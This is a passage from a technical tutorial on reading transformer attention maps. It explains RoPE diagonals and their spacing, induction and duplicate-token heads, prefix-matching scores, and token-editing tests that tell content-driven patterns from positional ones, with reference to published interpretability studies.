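| Column | Change slowly | Attended key stays fixed | Slow |
| Single diagonal | Change slowly | Change slowly | No condition |
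| Parallel diagonals | Change slowly | Change slowly | Fast enough to repeat within the text |
| Pattern repeating every *L* tokens | Repeat every *L* tokens | Repeat every *L* tokens | Makes nearly whole turns in *L* tokens |

A column needs a slow pair because the distance to the attended token grows by one with each row. If a fast pair dominated, its cosine would rise and fall, and the column would break into dashes. In one head with a clear column, Yang and colleagues found that a single slow pair accounted for about 51% of the weight at the attended token.

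The condition for a diagonal has two shortcomings. It restricts only the difference between each entry and its neighbour, and many small differences can add up to a large change over hundreds of tokens. It also implies that the logit stays nearly constant along *every* diagonal, so it explains why a line is continuous but not why the line lies at one distance rather than another.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effects of RoPE and query similarity separately in one head with a very smooth diagonal. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring queries was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. When they switched RoPE off for this head, the diagonal became rough and broken, and vertical streaks appeared. When they left RoPE on and partly shuffled the queries, the similarity dropped to 0.97 and scattered bright points appeared around the line. The clean line in this head depended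 on both RoPE and similar neighbouring queries, but a single head is limited evidence for a general rule.

Some diagonal pattern remained without rotation, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the similarity of nearby queries and keys. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase or topic, so a head that matches similar content tends to attend to nearby tokens. A broad, uneven band next to the main diagonal can therefore come from content alone.

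The last row of the table applies to text with a regular layout, such as records that are all *L* tokens long. The pattern repeats every *L* tokens both down and across the map. Rotation strengthens it only if the dominant pair is back near its starting angle after *L* tokens. For example, a pair that turns once every 18.5 tokens completes two turns in 37 tokens, so it strengthens the pattern in 37-token records. In 28-token records it completes about one and a half turns, so its contribution changes sign from one record to the next.

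### Parallel diagonals and their spacing

When one pair dominates the logit, the sum of cosines reduces to a single wave. Each crest of the wave produces a diagonal, so the map shows several parallel lines at equal distances. The spacing is the number of tokens the pair needs for a full turn:

$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_m} = 2\pi\, c^{2m/d}$$

For *d* = 128 and pair 5, a base of 1,000,000 makes the power 10<sup>0.469</sup>, or 2.94, so the lines are about 18.5 tokens apart. With a base of 100,000, the power is 10<sup>0.391</sup>, or 2.46, and the lines are about 15.4 tokens apart. Tokens have whole-number positions, so a spacing of 18.5 will look slightly uneven on the map. If the first line is at distance 1, the second is near 19 or 20 and the third is at 38.

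The spacing grows quickly with the pair number:

| Pair | Spacing, base 1,000,000 | Spacing, base 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 54 | 38 |
| 20 | 471 | 229 |
| 40 | 35,000 | 8,400 |

You can also use the table in reverse, to find the pair from the spacing between lines. In a model with a base of 1,000,000, lines 54 tokens apart point to pair 10. Some models rescale their rotation speeds for long texts, and for those you have to use the rescaled speeds in the calculation.

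Yang and colleagues tested the formula on a head in Qwen2.5 with a single visible diagonal. When they moved the dominant entries of the head's keys from a slow pair to faster ones, parallel diagonals appeared, and these were closer together for faster pairs. Reducing the base from 1,000,000 to 100,000 also brought the lines closer together, as the formula predicts. The lines faded at long distances, which they attribute to queries and keys becoming less similar the further apart they are. The intervention confirms the geometry of RoPE, but it doesn't show how many heads have these patterns naturally, because Yang and colleagues constructed them by hand.

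The paper places the original dominant channel at *m* = 124 and gives its period as about 2.4 million tokens. However, the formula gives 2.65 trillion for *m* = 124, and a head with 64 pairs has no pair 124. The 124 seems to be the position of a single entry among the 128 in the key. Qwen2.5 pairs entry 0 with entry 64, entry 1 with entry 65, and so on, so entry 124 belongs to pair 60. For pair 60 the formula gives 2.65 million, which is close to the paper's figure. Entries below 64 have the same number as their pair, so the example at *m* = 5 works without conversion.

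#### Lines that repeat by accident

Parallel lines can also appear when many pairs contribute. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) show this in head 20 of the first layer of Qwen3-8B, with attention averaged over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. The head is a previous-token head, but part of its attention goes to many fainter diagonals further back, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals.

In the three-pair head from the worked example, the pairs make exactly 20, 8 and 1 full turns after 72 more tokens, so all three cosines return to 1. The head therefore has a second diagonal at a distance of 73 tokens, just as strong as the intended one. Du and colleagues prove more generally that, in heads with constant queries and keys, the logit comes within any chosen margin of its maximum at infinitely many distances. In a head with 64 pairs, a near-perfect recurrence may lie far beyond the end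 of any real text, but the fast pairs realign much sooner, which is enough to produce a faint extra diagonal.

Their remedy is to drop each pair's contribution beyond its first full turn. The ghosts disappeared from the map, and Qwen3-8B's average score on a long-text benchmark rose from 35.7 to 40.0 without retraining. Three of the other four models also improved by smaller amounts, but Llama3.1-8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The change affects the logits of all heads, so we can't tell from these scores whether the ghosts themselves were harmful.

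In a more informative, controlled experiment, Du and colleagues trained small models on 2,048-token stretches of a number sequence in which each term depends only on the previous four, then tested them on 4,096-token stretches. At the longer length, the standard model kept 76.7% of the attention it had given to nearby tokens, and the model with their change kept 82.8%. The difference fits the idea that longer texts contain more ghosts, which draw attention away from the useful tokens.

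This is another possible explanation for the faint lines at distances like 937. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* treats diagonals as a way to pass information over a fixed distance, but Du and colleagues argue that some of them are by-products of rotation. Nobody has tested whether the tokens 937 places back contribute anything useful to that head in Qwen2.5. When a bright line at distance 1 appears with several faint ones further back, there is reason to suspect that the faint ones are ghosts.

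### Are fast pairs enough to explain diagonals?

An earlier paper by Barbero and other colleagues, *Round and Round We Go!* (2025), started a disagreement about the role of frequency. As *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* summarises it, models like Gemma-7B use fast pairs to build positional heads and slow pairs to carry meaning. The results of the frequency experiment are largely consistent with this, though medium pairs also contribute. Yang and colleagues object that their own condition for a diagonal doesn't include frequency. In their example, the dominant pair in the head with a single clean diagonal was one of the slowest.

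However, that pair can't determine where the line falls. It takes 2.65 million tokens to complete a turn, so it rotates by less than one degree over 6,000 tokens. It therefore adds nearly the same amount to every logit in a row and hardly affects the attention shares. The preference for one distance must come from something that changes from one token to the next. This could be a faster-rotating pair with less weight, or the similarity between nearby tokens that produced the rough diagonal when RoPE was off.

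The two positions are mostly compatible once we separate these questions. Steady queries and keys explain why the line continues through the whole text. Fast pairs best explain a thin line at an exact distance, such as two tokens back, because slower pairs can't distinguish neighbouring tokens. The evidence that fast pairs are necessary is incomplete, since the frequency experiment switched off only six of them at a time.

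### GPT-2's route to the previous token

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors instead of rotation. GPT-2 small doesn't need to match each vector exactly with the one before it to find the previous token. If every ten neighbouring tokens share the average of their position vectors, the maps of its main previous-token heads hardly change. The model can also still repeat " apple orange" and " orange apple" in the right order, giving the correct first word a probability of over 99%.

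The causal mask provides the missing information about order, because a token can attend to its predecessor but not to its successor. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the preceding tokens, and their output to the residual stream reflects how far along the text each token is. When we stop every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, the diagonal of head 11 in layer 4 breaks, even with the original position vectors in place.

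Head 2 of layer 2 and head 3 of layer 3 find the previous token by elimination. Their logits rise towards later tokens, so on its own the rule would favour tokens that come after the current one. The mask excludes those. The heads also give a low logit to any token that resembles the current one, which excludes the current token itself. The highest remaining logit belongs to the previous token. With invented numbers, a row might look like this:

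| | 3 back | 2 back | 1 back | Current | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the mask | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Share | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0 |

This method gives a blurred diagonal, because the token two places back also scores fairly well. It also fails when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then resembles the current one and also gets a low logit. Head 11's diagonal does have an irregularity where a token repeats immediately, so even GPT-2's most regular positional head depends slightly on content.

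Head 11 works differently from the earlier heads. Its logits have a distinct peak one place back, which it seems to build from the output of at least six previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3. The effect of averaging the positional information in groups of ten supports this. Averaging just before layer 2 badly weakens the diagonal of head 2 in that layer, but averaging just before layer 4 has little effect on head 11, since the earlier heads have already recorded which token came before.

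A RoPE model can produce a previous-token diagonal in its first layer, as Qwen3-8B does, but the cleanest one in GPT-2 small is in layer 4. The spacing formula doesn't apply to GPT-2, so parallel diagonals in its maps must have another cause, such as lines of equal length in the text.

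## Reading diagonals produced by repeated text

A previous-token head attends one token back in any text. Other heads attend along a diagonal only where the text repeats, at a distance that depends on how far apart the copies are. These repeat diagonals are easiest to see when the input is a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, because random text has no grammar or topic that could explain the pattern.

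### Where the stripes fall

Suppose a text consists of 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 tokens. Token 26 matches token 1, token 27 matches token 2, and so on. A *duplicate-token head* attends from each token to its earlier copy, 25 places back. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy, 24 places back. The maps below show both heads on a shorter text, in which four tokens occur three times.

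```
         duplicate-token head    induction head
 1 A     .                       .
 2 B     ..                      ..
 3 C     ...                     ...
 4 D     ....                    ....
 5 A     #....                   .#...
 6 B     .#....                  ..#...
 7 C     ..#....                 ...#...
 8 D     ...#....                ....#...
 9 A     #...#....               .#...#...
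10 B     .#...#....              ..#...#...
11 C     ..#...#....             ...#...#...
12 D     ...#...#....            ....#...#...
```

Both stripes start in the second copy. The third copy has two stripes for each head, because each token now has two earlier copies. The induction stripe includes the last token of each copy, since the token after the first D is the A that opens the second copy. With 25 tokens, the offsets are:

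| Rows | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | none | none |
| 26–50 | 25 | 24 |
| 51–75 | 25 and 50 | 24 and 49 |
| 76–100 | 25, 50 and 75 | 24, 49 and 74 |

The two kinds of stripe are only one column apart, so it is safer to read the offset from the numbers than from the image. A BOS token shifts rows and columns equally, so it doesn't change the offset.

On these two copies, a head that always attends 24 places back would produce nearly the same map as a head that responds to the repetition, because only one row in the first copy (row 25) has a token 24 places earlier. Adding fifty unrepeated tokens before the first copy removes the ambiguity, since only the positional head would continue its line through them. Changing the distance between the copies also distinguishes the two heads.

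### Short stripes in ordinary text

In ordinary text, the copies are usually short and irregularly spaced. For example, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) looks for induction heads with the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so an induction head should attend from later occurrences of "D" to the first "urs", and from later occurrences of "urs" to the first "ley". Here is an idealised map for such a head, assuming "Dudley" is a single token. The first six tokens are "Mr", ".", "D", "urs", "ley" and a comma.

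```
 7 Mrs      .......
 8 .        ..#.....
 9 D        ...#.....
10 urs      ....#.....
11 ley      .....#.....
12 ,        ......#.....
13 Dudley   .............
14 D        ...#.....#....
15 urs      ....#.....#....
16 ley      .....#.....#....
```

The second "Dursley" comes six tokens after the first, so its stripe is at offset 5. The stripe also covers the full stop and the comma because they repeat too. The third "Dursley" has two stripes, at offsets 4 and 10, one for each earlier occurrence. A head that attended a fixed distance back couldn't produce stripes at all three offsets.

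Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found these short diagonals in two second-layer heads of a small two-layer model. One first-layer head had an unbroken line directly below the main diagonal.

Duplicate-token heads are also active on ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", six tokens back, and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", five tokens back.

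The model doesn't need to predict "went" here. According to Wang and colleagues, later heads use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" has occurred twice and to locate the first occurrence. Still later heads avoid "John" and copy "Mary". So an entry in an induction stripe doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to repeat the attended token.

### How two heads produce the stripe

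An induction head has to attend to "urs" because "D" came before it. A single head working directly on the tokens can't do this, because its logit depends only on the token that attends and the token it attends to, and "urs" by itself contains no information about "D". The circuit that Elhage and colleagues first described combines two heads in different layers to do it.

In the token sequence "D", "urs", "ley", a comma, "Mrs" and "D" again, a previous-token head first records each token's predecessor, so the vector at "urs" encodes that "D" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "D" represents the current token, and its keys represent the recorded predecessors. The row below assumes a logit of 3 for a match and 0 otherwise.

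| | "D" | "urs" | "ley" | "," | "Mrs" | "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded predecessor | none | "D" | "urs" | "ley" | "," | "Mrs" |
| Logit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Finally, the OV circuit copies the attended token, "urs", and raises the probability that it comes next. The map labels the bright column "urs", but the head attends there because the query matched the "D" before it.

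In Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the term for this arrangement is K-composition, because the later head's keys read what an earlier head wrote. In simplified form, the logit is

$$\ell_{ij} \approx x_i^{\top} W x_{j-1}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the current token, *x<sub>j−1</sub>* is the vector of the token before the attended one, and *W* combines the weights of both heads. If *W* gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head matches repeated text. Olsson and colleagues could therefore also look for induction heads in the weights, without any text. In small models without MLPs, the result correlated well with what the heads did on repeated sequences.

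They also tested what a one-layer model lacks. In one experiment, they mixed each token's key with that of the token before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learned the proportion *s*, between 0 and 1, in training. Models with at least two layers normally develop induction heads abruptly early in training, after about 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models. At the same time, they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. An ordinary one-layer model doesn't go through this change, but a one-layer model with mixed keys does. This is good evidence that induction needs the key to contain information about the preceding token, and that having a second layer matters because it makes this possible.

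GPT-2 seems to have another route, which starts with a duplicate-token head. That head attends to the earlier copy of the current token and copies that earlier position into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. In text that repeats every 25 tokens, an early layer would have a stripe at offset 25 and a later layer one at offset 24. Olsson and colleagues report evidence for this mechanism in GPT-2 but not in their own models, which don't add positional vectors to the residual stream. Most current models use RoPE, which doesn't add them either, so this version of the mechanism isn't available to them.

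### How well the circuit explains real heads

The simple circuit explains only part of what induction heads do on ordinary text. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this on two-layer models by replacing a head's real attention with an idealised version and measuring how much of the damage from disabling the head this repaired. Olsson and colleagues published his results with their paper. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention repaired 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token repaired about 65%. The induction head also matched pairs of tokens, and adding this to the rule repaired another 10%.

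Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a stricter test on their two induction heads. They specified which information the heads needed, replaced all their other inputs with values from an unrelated text, and measured how much the prediction error changed at each token. An explanation would score 100% if the error didn't change at all, and 0% if it did no better than treating the heads as irrelevant.

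| Information the heads can use | Score |
|---|---|
| The simple two-head circuit | 28% |
| Also what other first-layer heads add about the same tokens | 49% |
| Also up to three recent tokens on each side of the match | 55% |
| Also how likely certain tokens are to recur | 74% |

The first score is low partly because of the method. Scherlis changed only the attention weights, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also restricted the information in the queries, keys and values. In their main results, they report 55% for the explanation with three recent tokens, but the errors they list separately imply 44%. The order of the improvements is more informative than the exact percentages.

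The last improvement concerns head 5, one of the two induction heads. It also attends to words that are likely to recur, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", whether or not the current token has occurred before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting". On a map, parroting appears as partial columns at these words, alongside the head's short diagonals.

Even exact induction can lead to a wrong prediction. In a news article that mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival", the model predicted "Folk" again after the next "Newport", but the text continued with "Jazz". The attention map for such a case looks like one where the prediction is correct.

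### The prefix-matching score

Induction stripes are easy to score because their offsets are known in advance. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat them four times, and put a start token in front. A head's *prefix-matching score* is its average attention, across ten such texts, to the tokens that an induction head should attend to. Without the start token, some heads that match repeated text in real documents score too low, perhaps because they need a token to attend to when they find no match.

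The term refers to the text before the attended token, which has to match the current text. Here is one way to compute the score for a single map `A` with a start token in row 0:

```python
def prefix_matching(A, n=25, copies=4):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n + 1, copies * n + 1):    # rows of copies 2 to 4
        for gap in range(n, i, n):            # distances to earlier copies
            total += A[i, i - gap + 1]        # the token after the copy
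    return total / (n * (copies - 1))
```

This function adds up the matching entries in each row and then averages over the rows. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a uniform head scores about 0.03. Averaging over individual entries instead limits the score to 0.5, because the 75 rows have 150 matching entries whose shares sum to at most 75. A score of 0.4 is therefore moderate under the first method but close to the maximum under the second.

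#### Which token to score

Some descriptions of the score name the wrong token. In its protocol, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* says that the head attends to tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Taken literally, this means the token before the earlier copy, 26 places back, but the paper's explanation of the circuit requires the token after that copy, 24 places back. A correction in September 2022 seems to have introduced the mistake, because the change log lists the original wording, "preceded by the current token", as an error, although it was right.

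Later papers state the target more clearly. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) averages the attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed that same token in earlier copies of the text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) defines the score by position. If the token at position *i* occurred before at position *j*, the score counts attention from *i* to *j* + 1.

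With the `+ 1` deleted, the code above measures attention to the earlier copy itself, which finds duplicate-token heads instead of induction heads. A clean induction head then scores close to 0. If a published score seems to contradict a visible stripe, the offset used to compute it is worth checking first.

#### What a high score leaves open

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying. The prefix-matching score measures only where the head attends. They measure copying separately by checking whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to (the model's score for a possible next token, before the final softmax). In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the attended token. The attention maps of these heads show the same stripe as those of induction heads.

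Crosbie and Shutova use only the prefix-matching score. They argue that this is enough because heads with high scores are usually induction heads, and many irrelevant heads also copy. They acknowledge that the heads they identify meet only a behavioural definition of induction heads. Using this score alone is reasonable for surveying a whole model, but the heads that lower the logit show that interpreting an individual stripe requires checking separately what the head copies.

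### Scores in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova measured the scores of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B on five texts, each made of 50 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged the results. About 30 heads (3%) scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest scores reached 0.98. A head that attends uniformly would score about 0.016 on these texts if the matching entries in each row are summed. Crosbie and Shutova can't have averaged over every matching entry separately, because that would limit the score to 0.5. High-scoring heads were spread over various layers, both in this model and in InternLM2-20B.

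How deep induction heads appear depends on the size of the model. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small models without MLPs, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. Tom Lieberum repeated the test on public models and found probable induction heads from about the middle layers onward in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. When the prompt contained the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice, one head in GPT2-XL attended from almost every token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first.

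In 2026, Pouw and colleagues scored the heads of SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on sequences of text and speech tokens. Of the 50 heads that scored highest on text, 25 were also among the 50 that scored highest on speech. On random text, Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM. The training on speech may have weakened SpiritLM's induction heads, but the researchers call for further work to confirm this.

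They also computed the score on realistic prompts, where matches occur at irregular distances. The scores were distributed across heads much as they were on random tokens. This is evidence that the random-token test finds heads that match content, because a head that always attended a fixed distance back could score well only on evenly spaced copies.

Luger and colleagues also measure the score on ordinary text in their HeadVis tool. This covers the kind of text the model normally processes, but the score counts only exact token matches, so a head that matches synonyms or sounds can have a low score.

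### Which copy a head attends to

When a phrase occurs many times, an induction head can attend to what followed its first occurrence, its latest one, or all of them. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 mostly attended to the latest copy, head 6 gave the first copy the most attention, and head 4 spread its attention over all of them. Head 7 also attended to all the copies, along with the tokens around each match.

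These preferences produce different maps. In the example below, a three-token phrase occurs four times, and the map starts with the second copy.

```
        latest copy      first copy
 4 A    .#..             .#..
 5 B    ..#..            ..#..
 6 C    ...#..           ...#..
 7 A    ....#..          .#.....
 8 B    .....#..         ..#.....
 9 C    ......#..        ...#.....
10 A    .......#..       .#........
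11 B    ........#..      ..#........
12 C    .........#..     ...#........
```

A head that attends mostly to the latest copy produces one long diagonal, which can look like a fixed-offset diagonal. If a head attends mostly to the first copy, the offset grows with each repetition, so its map shows short diagonal stripes stacked in the same columns. In a small image, this stack can blur into a broad vertical band.

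Which earlier token a head attends to also depends on what came before the current token. Suppose a text contains "red fox runs" and "grey fox sleeps", followed by "grey fox" again. At the last "fox", a head that matches only "fox" will attend to both "runs" and "sleeps", while one that matches "grey fox" will attend more to "sleeps".

Saanum and Schulz tested this with three scrambled versions of the Shakespeare phrase, each repeated three times in mixed order. The versions contained the same tokens, so a head couldn't tell them apart by matching a single token. Head 7 at first spread its attention over all the earlier versions, but later attended mainly to copies of the current version. In another test, they scrambled one of seven otherwise identical copies, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that copy.

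They suggest that the heads adapt during the text, perhaps using a signal about prediction errors. But much of this could be explained without such a signal if the heads match several recent tokens, as those in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model do. A scrambled copy contains few of the right two- or three-token sequences, and a head can attend more to the current version only after that version has already appeared. The study examined a few heads in one layer of one model and didn't test these explanations against each other.

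### Copying whole words

Some heads attend to the end of the next word in the earlier copy, instead of its first token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls these *concept induction heads* and the usual kind *token induction heads*. One of its examples repeats the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane", whose last word Llama-2-7b splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model processes the "the" just before the repeated "windowpane", token induction heads attend to the earlier "window", while concept induction heads attend to the earlier "ane", where the vector is more likely to represent the whole word.

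This shifts part of the stripe. If two copies start *g* tokens apart and the next word has *m* tokens, a token induction head attends *g* − 1 places back and a concept induction head attends *g* − *m* places back. The two distances are equal for a one-token word, but for "windowpane" the concept head's entry is two columns further right. The concept head's line is therefore ragged where words have different numbers of tokens.

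Feucht and colleagues identified these heads by their effects before looking at where they attend. They put a word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing") after a series of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens. They recorded each head's output at the last random token before the word should recur, and inserted it into a run where the first half of the text was different. If this raised the probability of "ax", the *second* piece of the word, the head was probably carrying more than the next token. To find token induction heads, they used only random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

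Next they measured attention to the first and last tokens of the upcoming material. In Llama-2-7b, a head's effect on the next token correlated at 0.63 with its attention to that token. Its effect on the second piece of a word correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the word's last token. Attention is a useful but imperfect guide to which heads copy whole words. Some heads do both kinds of copying, such as head 2 of layer 11, which ranked third for copying single tokens but also attended to "ane".

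Their attention scores aren't directly comparable with ordinary prefix-matching scores, because they take the length of the value vectors into account:

$$\tilde A(i,j) = \frac{A(i,j)\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_{k \le i} A(i,k)\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Suppose a head gives BOS 0.90 of its attention and the matching token 0.10, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Weighting attention by these lengths raises the matching token's share to 0.20 / (0.09 + 0.20), or 0.69. This makes it easier to spot a head that attends mostly to BOS but still copies something. In a plain map of the same head, the first column would dominate.

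A head's depth in the model doesn't reliably show whether it is a concept or token induction head. Feucht and colleagues found concept induction heads mainly in the early-middle layers of four models, while token induction heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found mostly literal copying in early layers and looser matching in the middle layers. The studies used different models and measures, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

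### Matching by sound

Induction can also work between tokens that are not identical. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a head could match words with similar meanings, such as the same word in two languages, and copy what followed the earlier one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

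One example is a head that responds to rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't occurred before, so the head can't be matching an exact repeat. In the same text, the head also performs ordinary induction, for example attending from the "'m" in "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

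To explain the match, Luger and colleagues split the logit into contributions from pairs of features, which are interpretable parts of the model's internal state. In literal induction, a feature for the current token would match a feature for "comes after that token". Here, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break and promoted another one, as it does in literal induction.

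This entry on the map connects two rhyming lines. The head attends from "gleam" once that word is already in the text, and it promotes a line break. In effect, it predicts that the line ends here because an earlier line ended after a similar sound. A reader could easily misread the entry as showing that the head helps the model choose "gleam" as a rhyme for "dream".

The feature analysis covers one pair of tokens and gives only the strongest contributions. Luger and colleagues didn't report changing the sound of "gleam" to see whether the attention disappears, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

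Matching by sound also doesn't produce a stripe. If two rhyming lines otherwise differ, their other tokens have nothing to match, and the map shows a single bright point at the end of the later line. Each further line with the same rhyme can add more points, at distances that depend on line length. These points would look like scattered attention to line breaks, and they would not count toward the prefix-matching score.

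## Testing whether a pattern follows content or position

The entry where "gleam" attends to a line break would look the same whether the head responds to line breaks in general or attends a fixed distance back, so one map can't distinguish these explanations. The reader can often distinguish them by editing the text and comparing the new map with the old one, provided they first work out where the bright entries would appear under each explanation.

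There are three possible explanations for a pattern. It is a *drawing artefact* if it comes from the colour scale, rescaling, averaging or image size, and the raw weights are no different from what a head with no preference would produce. It has a *positional mechanism* if it depends on the tokens' positions, and a *content mechanism* if it depends on their identities.

Looking for artefacts first makes sense because many of them remain however the text changes. A uniform head's bright top-left corner, for example, also appears with random tokens, so it could be mistaken for a positional pattern. Plotting the raw weights at full size and dividing them by the even share removes this corner but keeps a real line. The reader can then choose an edit from the table, mark the entries that each hypothesis predicts, and compare the attention at those entries before and after the edit.

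| Edit | If content produces the pattern | If position produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with random tokens | Columns at particular words and repeat stripes disappear | Diagonals and first-token columns stay |
| Change the gap between two copies of a phrase | The stripe's offset changes by the same amount | The offset stays the same |
| Replace or move a line break, keeping the length | The column disappears or moves with the break | The column stays at the same token number |
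| Make the lines unequal in length | Bright entries follow the breaks, at varying distances | Bright entries stay at one distance |
| Replace or remove the first token | The column fades | The column stays at whatever token comes first |
| Add a constant to all position numbers | Nothing changes | Nothing changes if the head uses distance; a column tied to a position number weakens or moves |

Editing the list of token IDs is safer than editing the text, because a tokenizer may merge a moved line break with its new neighbour and change the number of tokens. The rows above the edit should stay the same. If they change by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake.

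The random-token test gave a clear result in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, where most of the diagonals remained when the input was random tokens. The first-token test is often less decisive. When BOS was moved in Llama-2-7B, many heads had a sink at both its old and new positions. Replacing the first token is cleaner than removing it, because removal also shifts every other token by one position.

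### A phrase that moves

Suppose a 12-token phrase appears at tokens 10–21 and again at tokens 50–61, and a head has a bright diagonal segment at offset 39 in rows 50–61. Token 50 repeats token 10 and attends to token 11, so this looks like an induction stripe. To test whether it is one, we insert seven tokens between the copies. As a control, we insert the same seven tokens before the first copy instead, which moves both copies without changing the distance between them.

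| | Original text | Seven tokens between the copies | Seven tokens before both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | tokens 50–61 | tokens 57–68 | tokens 57–68 |
| Induction stripe | offset 39, rows 50–61 | offset 46, rows 57–68 | offset 39, rows 57–68 |
| Duplicate-token stripe | offset 40, rows 50–61 | offset 47, rows 57–68 | offset 40, rows 57–68 |
| Positional diagonal | offset 39, row 40 to the end | offset 39, row 40 to the end | offset 39, row 40 to the end |

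The main comparison is between the average attention at offset 46 and at offset 39, both taken over rows 57–68 of the edited map. Attention spread evenly would give each token about 0.016 in these rows. If the average is 0.55 at offset 46 and 0.01 at offset 39, the head follows the phrase, while the reverse means it attends a fixed distance back. If both averages are low and the stripe also vanishes in the control, this suggests that the extra tokens disturbed the head.

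The inserted tokens should not occur anywhere else in the text, or they will produce matches of their own. It also helps to repeat the test with a different number of tokens, such as 11, because a head with parallel RoPE diagonals might happen to have one close to offset 46 but is unlikely to have another at offset 50.

Real stripes are often blurred. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that heads with high induction scores tend to attend to the whole neighbourhood of the earlier copy. After the insertion, this blur should move with the stripe. We can check this by averaging the attention by distance from the earlier copy instead of from the current token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) similarly summarises the attention of GPT-2's induction heads by relative lag.

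### A line break that moves

For the second case, take a text with line breaks at tokens 12 and 25 and a bright column at token 12. One edit replaces the first break with a word. Another takes the break out and puts it back at token 18, so that six words move one place to the left. Both keep the length the same, and the results can distinguish four explanations:

| The column depends on | Original text | Break replaced by a word | Break moved to token 18 |
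|---|---|---|---|
| Any line break | 12 and 25 | 25 | 18 and 25 |
| The first line break | 12 | 25 | 18 |
| The latest line break | 12 in rows 13–25, then 25 | 25 | 18 in rows 19–25, then 25 |
| Token number 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the column remains when a full stop replaces the line break but disappears when a word does, the head responds to a wider class of delimiters than line breaks. Replacing the break also joins two lines into one, which changes the behaviour of heads that depend on distance from the last break. Moving the break affects these heads less.

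The second row of the table describes a content mechanism that also depends on order. Evidence for it comes from Mistral-7B, where Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the length of each token's vector at layer 2, using passages from novels. The vector at the first line break was 712 times as long as the median token's, and the vector at BOS was 614 times as long. The vectors at the second, third and tenth line breaks were of ordinary length. If the same mechanism produces the column, replacing the first line break should move the column to the next one. Someone who tried only this edit and looked only at token 12 would see the column disappear and miss the role of order.

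In a RoPE model, the least likely explanation is that the pattern depends on a token being number 12 in the sequence, because the attention logits depend on the distance between tokens. This explanation is more plausible in a model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2.

### Shifting the position numbers

Adding a constant to every position number shifts the text's position without changing its tokens. In GPT-2, adding 10 gives the first token the position vector normally used for the eleventh. A first-token column that relies on the position vector should weaken, whereas a previous-token diagonal should mostly remain. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) includes code for a shift of this size and compares attention before and after shifts in GPT-2, RoBERTa and BART. RoBERTa was much more robust to the shifts. In GPT-2, the shift and the text together must fit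 within 1,024 positions.

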